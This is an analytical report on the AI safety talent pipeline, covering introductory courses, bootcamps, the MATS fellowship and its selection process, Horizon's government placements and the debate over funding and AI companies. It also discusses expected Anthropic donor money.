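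### Early descriptions of the pipeline

*What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (MichaelA, 2021) covered research across effective altruism, including AI safety. There were plenty of important open questions, funders who wanted answers, and aspiring researchers, but they didn't come together often enough. Some newcomers picked unimportant questions or framed them badly. Others never started, because nobody had told them it was worth trying. People unsuited to research had no quick way to find out, so they kept applying for research jobs. MichaelA thought many senior people would happily give a newcomer a half-hour call, but that existing programmes took up too much of their time. MichaelA based this account largely on conversations, and regretted not having surveyed the people concerned.

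One commenter argued that a shortage doesn't prove anything is wrong, because donors create the demand for this kind of work and so something will always be in short supply. MichaelA replied that it was still useful to identify the scarcest resource and provide more of it.

A year later, *A visualization of some orgs in the AI Safety Pipeline* (Scher and Patel, 2022) presented a rough diagram of the route through AI safety. It ran left to right from learning the basics to professional research, and the height of each programme showed how many people it could take. Ryan Carey objected that the diagram left out universities. He wrote that most AI safety researchers do their first research with a professor on some other subject, then take a research master's or a PhD. He added that many undergraduates he met at EA Global conferences thought they would very probably have to drop out of university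 to work on AI safety. Scher was not very optimistic about academia but added a note about it to the diagram.

Carey's objection still applies to some newer maps. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists PhD students as people to recruit, but doesn't include a PhD as a way to learn the necessary skills.

### The stages

The table shows the usual order.

| Stage | What a person brings | What they leave with | Examples |
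|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course or student group | Curiosity about AI risk | An overview of the field, and others to discuss it with | BlueDot Impact, university groups |
| Technical bootcamp | Programming skills | Practical machine learning skills | ARENA, MLAB |
| Mentored fellowship | Relevant skills and some knowledge of the field | A research project and professional contacts | MATS, SPAR, GovAI |
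| Placement or job | Expertise or a record of good work | Experience in a laboratory, institute or government | Horizon Fellowship |
| New organisation | An idea and knowledge of what the field lacks | A team and a first project | Seldon Lab, BlueDot's incubator |

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* recommends starting with BlueDot, because nearly every other programme is more selective and a BlueDot certificate improves an applicant's chances. The next step is ARENA, a one-month bootcamp that begins with the fundamentals of deep learning. After that, a person might apply for a mentored research fellowship, a paid programme lasting some months in which a newcomer does research under an established researcher. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* warns that applicants to MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, have little chance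 if they have no other experience.

People can skip stages. Future policy advisers don't need a technical bootcamp, and experienced engineers may not need an introductory course. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, a guide, puts the safety course first. One commenter would have put it fourth or fifth, and was happy to hire engineers with good machine learning skills and let them learn about safety on the job. MLAB, an early bootcamp, also put engineering first. According to Scher, it taught machine learning to good software engineers who were likely to work on alignment later, and taught little about alignment itself.

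People who reach the last stage sometimes set up an earlier stage for others. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran student programmes at Stanford, noticed that newcomers had few summer research programmes to apply to and set one up online for about 70 people. Jeyapragasan, who was not a researcher, later thought that 70 might have been too many. But one participant, Lennart Heim, began working on compute governance, the regulation of the computing power behind AI, during his internship. Jeyapragasan credits that internship with largely starting the field.

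### From a reading group to 10,000 students

BlueDot Impact grew out of the Cambridge discussion group. Richard Ngo wrote a structured curriculum for the group, which ten leaders of AI safety groups tried out in early 2021. That summer 168 people took the course online. Each week for seven weeks, they read for about two hours and met for 90 minutes in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. The organisers had 28 facilitators, which limited how many applicants they could accept. About 120 participants (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

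The organisers founded BlueDot in 2022, and its first AI safety course under that name had 400 participants. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. It isn't clear whether the figures for 2023 and 2024 are yearly or running totals, but either way, at least half of the people trained by 2026 were trained after 2024. In 2025, BlueDot began offering its courses every month. The two courses that the *Roadmap* recommends take five and six days.

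An earlier count by 80,000 Hours found that nearly 1,000 of the first 7,000 or so participants, about one in seven, had full-time jobs in AI safety. Many might have found such jobs without BlueDot. 80,000 Hours calculated that if the courses had made each of the 1,000 only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has compared BlueDot's students with similar people who didn't take a course.

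Student groups do the same job less predictably. 80,000 Hours thinks they can greatly increase how many students enter the field, but that they easily collapse without strong organisers.

### Placing experts in government

A placement programme helps a person find a host organisation and pays them while they work there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs one for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of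 AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere to gain experience, but few programmes existed. Open Philanthropy agreed to try the idea and gave almost $3 million for the first fellows in 2022.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the 2027 cohort.

| Level | Typical experience | Possible hosts | Length | Base salary |
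|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | 12 months, sometimes renewed | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with leadership experience | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | 12 months, sometimes renewed | $190,000 or more |

Horizon's applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and take a short paid work test. They need to know their technology, from a job, a degree or serious private study, but don't need policy experience. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Horizon can test applicants far less than Open Philanthropy did in its three-month trials in 2018, partly because the host will see the fellow at work for months before deciding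 whether to offer a permanent job.

From January to March the fellows train part-time and online, usually while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

In April and May the fellows look for hosts. Each fellow decides which organisations to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them practise for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers. They usually start in the summer, nearly a year after applying. The host directs and supervises the work, while Horizon pays the salary, along with $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

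Horizon has raised its pay since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want low pay to put people off, but that very high pay would attract people who wouldn't stay in government afterwards. The fellowship was meant to lead to a career in public service, so he needed fellows who would eventually accept a government salary.

### What happens to the fellows

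By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The advertisement named staff capacity as the biggest obstacle to further growth. One early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks. Another worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, which then hired the fellow full-time.

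Horizon says that nearly all its fellows find a host and that over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. The first figure is limited evidence that fellows are useful, because Horizon has already selected the candidates and hosts don't have to pay them. The second is better evidence, because an employer has to choose to hire them after the fellowship ends. But people who apply to Horizon already want to work in policy, and some would have found policy jobs without it.

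For its donor assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Everyone who had completed the fellowship by then was still working in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to be confident about the effect on their careers. Horizon could learn more by tracking the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them also ended up in policy jobs, the fellowship would be making less difference than its fellows' careers suggest.

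Since 2025 Horizon has also run a Career Accelerator for people who want to find policy work themselves. It provides grants of up to $100,000, mentors, training and help with applications. The first two cohorts had over 60 participants, and Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more a year. It can take more people than the fellowship partly because it doesn't have to pay each of them a full salary.

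### Who pays the senator's adviser

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was using this arrangement to fund more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

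Open Philanthropy had views on AI policy and links to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. If applied strictly, his rule would have barred Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI policy while Open Philanthropy was paying for them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which would have been easier to satisfy.

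Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and did not send them to particular offices. Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

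Politico found a document that seems to conflict with these replies. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said that ideological diversity was welcome and that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later description left out the sentence about shared interests.

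Politico had found fellows' biographies on Horizon's website and an account of their work on Open Philanthropy's, so Fortune (2023) overstated the story when it said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But the senators' constituents would hardly have known to look there, so Skaggs had a good case for clearer disclosure. A funder can also affect policy without giving instructions, by paying for experts on one subject and not on another. Zwetsloot hoped that government would eventually employ enough of its own experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

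### How the pipeline differs from CEA's funnel

CEA's 2018 funnel was meant to draw people closer to the centre of a movement, while the AI safety pipeline is meant to get them into a job. A Horizon fellow, for example, needs to understand AI or biotechnology but doesn't have to know anything about effective altruism.

At a 2023 conference, speakers in *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)* already treated effective altruism and AI safety as separate routes. Alix Pham, who helped run the movement's Swiss organisation, described one pipeline for the principles of effective altruism and another for work on a particular cause. Jessica McCurdy, then CEA's head of groups, thought people could quite plausibly enter AI safety without going through the whole effective altruism pipeline. However, Jeyapragasan, who had moved on from Stanford to start an AI safety group at MIT,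 was surprised by how many of its most involved members were already in effective altruism or joined it later.

The separate route is shorter, as Nash had hoped when he suggested sending people straight to the field that interested them. It also makes a person's motives harder to judge. CEA's funnel treated dedication as part of progress, whereas a fellowship that selects for research skill may train people who don't much mind what they work on. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* takes the view that many research fellows care little about existential risk and may prefer a job at an AI company to one at a safety organisation. It suggests setting aside time in fellowships to discuss why the risks matter, but leaves open whether this would do more good than harm.

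The pipeline also has no single planner. CEA could review its whole funnel and move staff between steps, although it depended on other employers for most of the jobs at the end. In AI safety, one organisation teaches the course, another runs the bootcamp and a third chooses the fellows. Each can improve its programme without waiting for the others, but it can also meet its targets while its graduates fail to get into the next programme, and no organisation is responsible for finding out why.

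By 2023, Pham had seen people hear about existential risk at welcoming, open events, decide they wanted to contribute, and then find a very competitive field with few places to develop their skills. Pham wanted local organisers to create more opportunities at this intermediate level.

More recently, a similar problem has appeared later in the pipeline. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes "fellowship hopping", in which people take one fellowship after another and never start a permanent job. The author at first treats this as a fault in the pipeline, then points out that most of these people are applying for jobs and not getting them. One reader mentioned employers who receive 300 to 500 applications for each position. Better careers advice might help a few applicants, but it wouldn't create more positions.

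Some organisations have dealt with part of the problem by running several stages themselves. Horizon trains and pays its fellows and introduces them to hosts, so its staff will notice if somebody has nowhere to go. BlueDot has added in-person programmes and grants for changing careers to its courses. Applicants still have to work out for themselves how to move from one organisation to another. The *Overview* suggests that fellowships should tell the people they reject which programmes to try first. Many already do, and some employers now link to courses in their rejection letters.

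## The case for paying for talent programmes and the fear that they feed AI companies

Coefficient Giving pays for many of the programmes in this pipeline, including MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, CEA and student groups. Its capacity-building team tries to increase the number of talented people working on global catastrophic risks, and now concentrates on AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It has 11 staff, a third of the people who make Coefficient Giving's AI grants. In March 2026 one of them, Asya Bergal, explained the reasons for this spending.

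### The multiplier argument

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) begins by comparing two ways a person could spend a small amount of time. They could do direct work, such as research or policy, or they could get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend almost doubles what the person achieves, because the friend's whole career counts towards it.

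Suppose, for illustration, that the recruiter has 30 working years left and spends one of them bringing the friend, who would otherwise have done something unrelated, into the field. The field gets 29 years of work from the recruiter and 30 from the friend, a total of 59 instead of 30.

Bergal calls this the naive version. It depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been, and on how easy it is to move people of similar talent. A rough formula for the gain is:

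years gained = recruit's working years × recruit's relative ability × chance that the recruiter made the difference

| Invented case | Working years | Relative ability | Chance of making the difference | Years gained for one year spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The naive version | 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Cautious | 30 | 50% | 20% | 3 |
| Cautious, and the work only matters for three more years | 3 | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |

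The case for funding recruitment holds under quite cautious assumptions about the recruits, but not if AI timelines are also short. When a commenter raised timelines, Bergal replied that people often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students, so most programmes still look very good. She thought the worry had some force for programmes aimed at school pupils.

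The formula also assumes that there is a job for the friend. If the friend gets a post that another good applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between the two. The multiplier is therefore largest for recruits who can do what hardly anyone else can, or who create posts for others. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research plans and met Apollo's first members.

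Bergal concluded that many recent hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could start or help start a talent programme instead, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. He thought MATS was at the very least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting more safety research done.

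### Two surveys of people who stayed

Bergal's evidence that careers can be influenced comes largely from two surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the 2020 survey was meant to show which efforts had helped people into longtermist work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

Only invited people could take part. Rose explained in a companion post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum that advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested people whose careers looked especially valuable, preferably those whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, and each received $200 for a questionnaire that took about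 three hours. Advisers then weighted every respondent by the expected value of their career, so that helping one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as helping two with a weight of 50.

The survey asked about 34 organisations, writers, groups and discussion platforms. Organisations got 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and platforms 10–20%. On one measure that also included personal conversations, those conversations got about 30%. Rose had thought that a few efforts might have over 100 times the impact of the rest, but the differences were much smaller. A funder can take this as a reason to support a range of programmes. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40–55% of the credit given to local and student groups. These groups may have been unusually good, or the advisers may have known more people from those universities.

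In 2023 the team asked 329 people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence named in 2023 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
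| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course that BlueDot later ran | 5 | 2% |

The figures for MATS and the course are low mostly because both were new in 2020 to 2022, the period that the answers mainly reflect. For the same reason, the survey is a poor guide to much of what the team pays for now. Bergal warned against treating the results as up to date, and pointed out that some respondents had come through the organisations being studied. Respondents also knew that a funder of those organisations was asking the questions.

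Most people in both samples were doing this work or seemed likely to do it. Rose called the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". A student who found a group pushy and never came back wouldn't be in either survey, so a funder can't tell from these surveys whether a programme brought in more people than it drove away.

People who named a programme as an influence might have made the same career choice without it. About 197 of the 329 people in the sample (60%) named one. If, hypothetically, the programme they named was decisive for one in four of them, it changed about 49 careers, or 15% of the sample. If it was decisive for only one in twenty, it changed about ten.

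Bergal collected stories from people she considers successful, and they show how much such cases can differ. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours had persuaded him to find out about AI safety without first being sure it was right for him. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, thought her friends at Oxford who cared about AI safety had perhaps brought forward her own interest by six months. Both could truthfully name an effective altruist programme as a top influence. But if Brewer's estimate is right and Nanda would otherwise have spent 30 years in finance, the gain in his case was 60 times as large.

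### Do the programmes supply the companies?

Nanda now works at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu, another of Bergal's examples, went from leading Harvard's AI safety student group to alignment research at OpenAI. Some people in the field see such careers as the main purpose of a talent programme, and others see them as a drawback, because these companies build the systems that the field is worried about. Participants may also go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

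Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to this objection in May 2023 in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023). He wrote that most participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to discourage people who just wanted a start in the industry. It paid much less than a company internship, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, and expected them to know the material of an introductory course.

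Kidd estimated that adding one typical MATS participant to safety research would make up for adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy discoveries left and most capabilities researchers worked on things that mattered little, such as image generation. Even if a cohort produced five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, one additional safety researcher would offset them at the lower estimate.

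Kidd's defence is in tension with the multiplier argument. A programme that chooses people who already know and care about AI safety is less likely to train people for AI companies, but more of its graduates would have gone into safety anyway.

A commenter on Bergal's post applied similar reasoning to the whole field, with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

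Additional capabilities researchers may leave less time for safety work, so a better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers doesn't necessarily make the world safer. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and 5% more capabilities researchers would bring it forward to nine and a half. With 1,500 safety researchers, the field would get 1,500 × 9.5 = 14,250 researcher-years of safety work, compared with 10,000 from 1,000 researchers over ten years. That is still a large gain if the work can be divided among more people. But it leaves less time for anything that takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it, as some laws and treaties may.

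The actual split at MATS is much better than half and half. The same commenter cited an analysis of its former participants in which 49% were working or interning in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were in capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, that is 35 in safety for each one in capabilities. Kidd replied that data following people over time showed a lower ratio, about eight in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. He had meanwhile become more confident about how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets, and now thought the number was probably about 100, though ten "isn't crazy".

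If eight MATS alumni go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, the programme does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But this calculation counts everyone who completed the programme, including those who would have had the same job anyway. Suppose 90 people complete a programme, and 80 go into safety and 10 into capabilities. Without it, 60 would have worked in safety, 5 in capabilities and 25 elsewhere. The programme has then added 20 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, a ratio of 4:1. Other assumptions could as easily give a ratio higher than 8:1.

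It also matters which jobs count as safety. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that even safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. Their methods can help a company turn a model into a product, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas for building them. If 30 of the 80 safety graduates in the invented example joined such companies, someone who accepts this argument would count 50 people as helping and 40 as doing harm. Kidd's ratio can't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about how to classify the people it counts.

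A commenter on Bergal's post made a subtler version of the point. They argued that some alignment research works on today's models but may fail on much more capable ones, while speeding up AI development by making AI more useful. The commenter had once believed that nearly all alignment work was like this, but no longer did.

### Good programmes and bad ones

In the comments on Bergal's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that some talent programmes would be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad, and that the bad ones would undermine what the good ones had achieved. The best short test he offered was what positions people end up in. Bad programmes mostly send people where they have reasons to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves, while good ones put them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to be accurate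 about it.

The test has an advantage over a count of job titles because it depends on what an employer will reward after the programme ends. A safety post at an AI company would fare worse under it than under Kidd's ratio. But Habryka said he had no one-sentence rule for sorting programmes, and when another commenter asked which programmes were which, he didn't name any. MATS would be hard to classify, since its alumni include both AI company employees and the founder of Apollo, which tests the companies' models for deception. The test also favours the kind of work Habryka does.

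In the broadest version of the objection, one commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all exist because earlier efforts got people interested in the risks of AI. The commenter wasn't sure that these efforts should be blamed for the companies, but thought that if they should, they had probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka thought the total could plausibly be strongly negative, but he didn't think this was obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits broadly too. The same efforts produced people with a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and others now turn to them for advice. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Bergal agreed with much of this. She expected that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding,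 and wouldn't have gained enough extra time to make up for it.

All three accept that the founding of the companies might have to be counted when judging talent programmes. The remaining questions are factual ones about how many years sooner powerful AI is arriving because of those companies, and whether governments and researchers would have used those years well. None of the three estimates the number of years.

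History matters less for the next grant. Bergal argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a talent programme can hardly speed it up. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* gives the example of an influential 2022 memo, which warned that a mass movement would dilute the quality of AI safety. Some funders held back the growth of young organisations, but the leading AI companies still grew two- or threefold each year. A company that doubles every year has eight times as many staff after three years, and a few more graduates of a safety fellowship would barely change that. This is reassuring about typical graduates, who are also the people in Kidd's exchange rate, but less so about a rare graduate who might found the next big AI company.

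### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic is cited in this argument as a possible downside of earlier recruitment, but it may also become the field's largest source of money. Several of its leaders have close links with effective altruism. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works there. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

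In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (December 2025) argued that donors who shared this outlook should give sooner. Once Anthropic's staff could sell their shares, there might be billions of dollars more for the same causes, so a dollar given before then would do more good than one given after. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that talent programmes should also start before the money arrives, because they take time to set up and produce the good people and projects that become the bottleneck when money is plentiful. Todd had made a similar case in 2015, when he expected donations to outgrow the supply of skilled workers.

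Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what Anthropic's owners and staff have promised to charity. The table converts the paper's figures to the $83 price.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
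| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly after a lockup of up to 180 days |
| The company's match for those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| The founders' 80% | $112 billion | After a lockup of up to a year, if they keep their word |

In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' share at $37.8 billion. That share has since tripled in value on paper, but the founders' pledges are only "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend to do, according to the stock market filing. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold assets for future giving and don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

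The predicted surge in funding has not yet arrived. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of these is a programme to bring people into AI safety.

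This expectation is already changing what funders do. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for that kind of work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster.

No one knows how much will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about global health, animals and politics. But even one per cent of the employees' pledges and the company's match would be about $660 million, more than four times what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. Spread over ten years, it would be $66 million a year, less than half of the team's 2025 giving.

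More money would make people scarcer only if organisations used it to create jobs. Since some vacancies already attract hundreds of applicants, the first shortages would probably be of people who can start organisations, manage staff or judge grants.

Some organisations may not want the money. METR, which assesses the dangers of AI models, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to stay impartial. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, also reported fears that Anthropic's staff would favour charities that suit the company and avoid groups such as PauseAI, which want AI development to stop. A talent programme that depended on these donors would have a reason to prepare people for work Anthropic approves of, which is the kind of incentive Habryka warned about.

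## Mentored research fellowships

Kidd's ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs is for alumni of MATS, the best-known mentored research fellowship in the middle of the AI safety pipeline. MATS has published a good deal about how it chooses participants, what they do and where they go afterwards, including some results that raise doubts about its own methods.

### From one mentor to three cohorts a year

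MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wanted to help people who had finished a reading group but weren't yet doing research. Its organisers asked discussion leaders on the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid them for ten hours of work a week. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave them a reading list. Each participant then explained and extended an existing piece of research, and Hubinger used the results to decide who could go on to two months of original work. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the second cohort, in addition to its support for the first.

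MATS formerly stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML is machine learning and "theory" meant reasoning from first principles instead of running experiments. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it now stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security". Applicants choose from seven tracks, including experimental research, policy, systems security and biosecurity. One of the seven, added in autumn 2026, is for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

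MATS ran two cohorts a year in 2024 and added a third, in autumn, in 2026. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and by that August MATS had supported more than 630 researchers. Its terms have also improved quickly. The compute budget in the table pays for training and running AI models.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
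| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks |

The stipend for twelve weeks thus rose by 28% from MATS's advertised summer terms to its winter terms. Fellows also get free travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend. But the survey didn't include people who had stayed away because of the money, so it can't show whether higher pay attracts different people.

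### Choosing 120 people from 2,200

Mentors used to do most of the selection at MATS. In 2024 the program judged applicants mainly on their research experience and their answers to questions that each mentor had set. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one applicant who could choose among 40 mentors, interviewed with 12 and received offers from five. In summer 2026 MATS began to review applications centrally before mentors saw them.

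The process for winter 2027, as MATS describes it, has three stages:

- **General application:** Applicants describe their background, write two long answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test.
- **Central evaluation:** Applicants for the empirical track take one or two tests of coding and research judgement, of which the coding test lasts three to five hours. Those who pass, along with successful applicants to the other tracks, then choose "streams". A stream is a research agenda with one or more mentors.
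- **Mentor review:** Mentors hold interviews, set further tests and rank the applicants they want. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' own and makes each successful person a single offer.

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 1,059 (48%) of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 reached the mentors. About 120 of those (11%) received an offer, and 108 accepted. Forty of the 108 joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 joined one of their top three.

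To decide which empirical applicants the mentors would see, MATS had a language model grade them and combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 for research experience directly related to the streams, 0.85 for adjacent work and 0.60 for distant work. As an invented example, suppose two applicants both get 8 out of ten for research, 6 for technical skills and 7 for soft skills. The one with directly relevant research scores 7.15 and the one from a distant field scores 5.55. The second applicant could not make up the difference through technical skills alone, because that would take a grade of 10.6. MATS welcomes people from other fields, but this formula made it hard for them to get in based on their earlier research.

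MATS (2026) also tested whether its selection methods pick the right people. In three cohorts, a good score on the standard coding test made admission considerably more likely but had almost no relation to how highly mentors later rated the fellow. MATS (2026) recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. Mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom presumably code well, so the finding doesn't show that weak programmers would have done equally well. The winter 2027 process still includes a coding test.

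Everything in the application combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Whether an applicant near the cut-off gets in therefore depends partly on luck. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten across four cohorts, even though the selection process changed. According to the analysis, the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does.

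All this checking takes up unsuccessful applicants' time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports 22 hours spent applying to MATS, including 13 on questions for particular streams, without an offer. For the next cohort, MATS (2026) shortened the initial application so that most people could finish it in an hour or two.

### Twelve weeks, then up to a year

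Fellows spend the first weeks choosing a project. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a stream led by Anthropic researchers in which mentors pitch their ideas at an opening session. Fellows try out the ones they like for about a week, then state their preferences and start on a project in the second week. Other mentors offer a short list of projects or set the direction themselves. Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

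Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. Meetings at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, often total two or three hours a week. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and says, "I will not debug code."

Much of the other help comes from research managers, staff who meet most fellows and mentors every week. They track progress, help with stalled projects and give advice on careers or publication. When MATS surveyed mentors after the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor valued their help at $3,000 and reported getting 10% more done. Fellows also learn from one another. In the 2024 alumni survey, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Alumni got less from mentors who had little time or experience.

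After the main programme, about 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension, which lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts six to twelve. MATS selects them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work, and accepts about 80% of those who apply. If both percentages describe the same cohorts, roughly 94% of fellows apply. If every extension lasted six months, the average fellow would spend 12 weeks in the main programme and 19.5 in the extension (75% of 26), so the extension would make up about 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS. A fellow who takes a six-month extension spends about nine months there in total.

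### What employers look for in a former fellow

A fellowship trains people, tests whether they can do research, vouches for the good ones and introduces them to the field. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills. Testing wasn't among the main answers, perhaps because it mostly benefits whoever hires the fellow.

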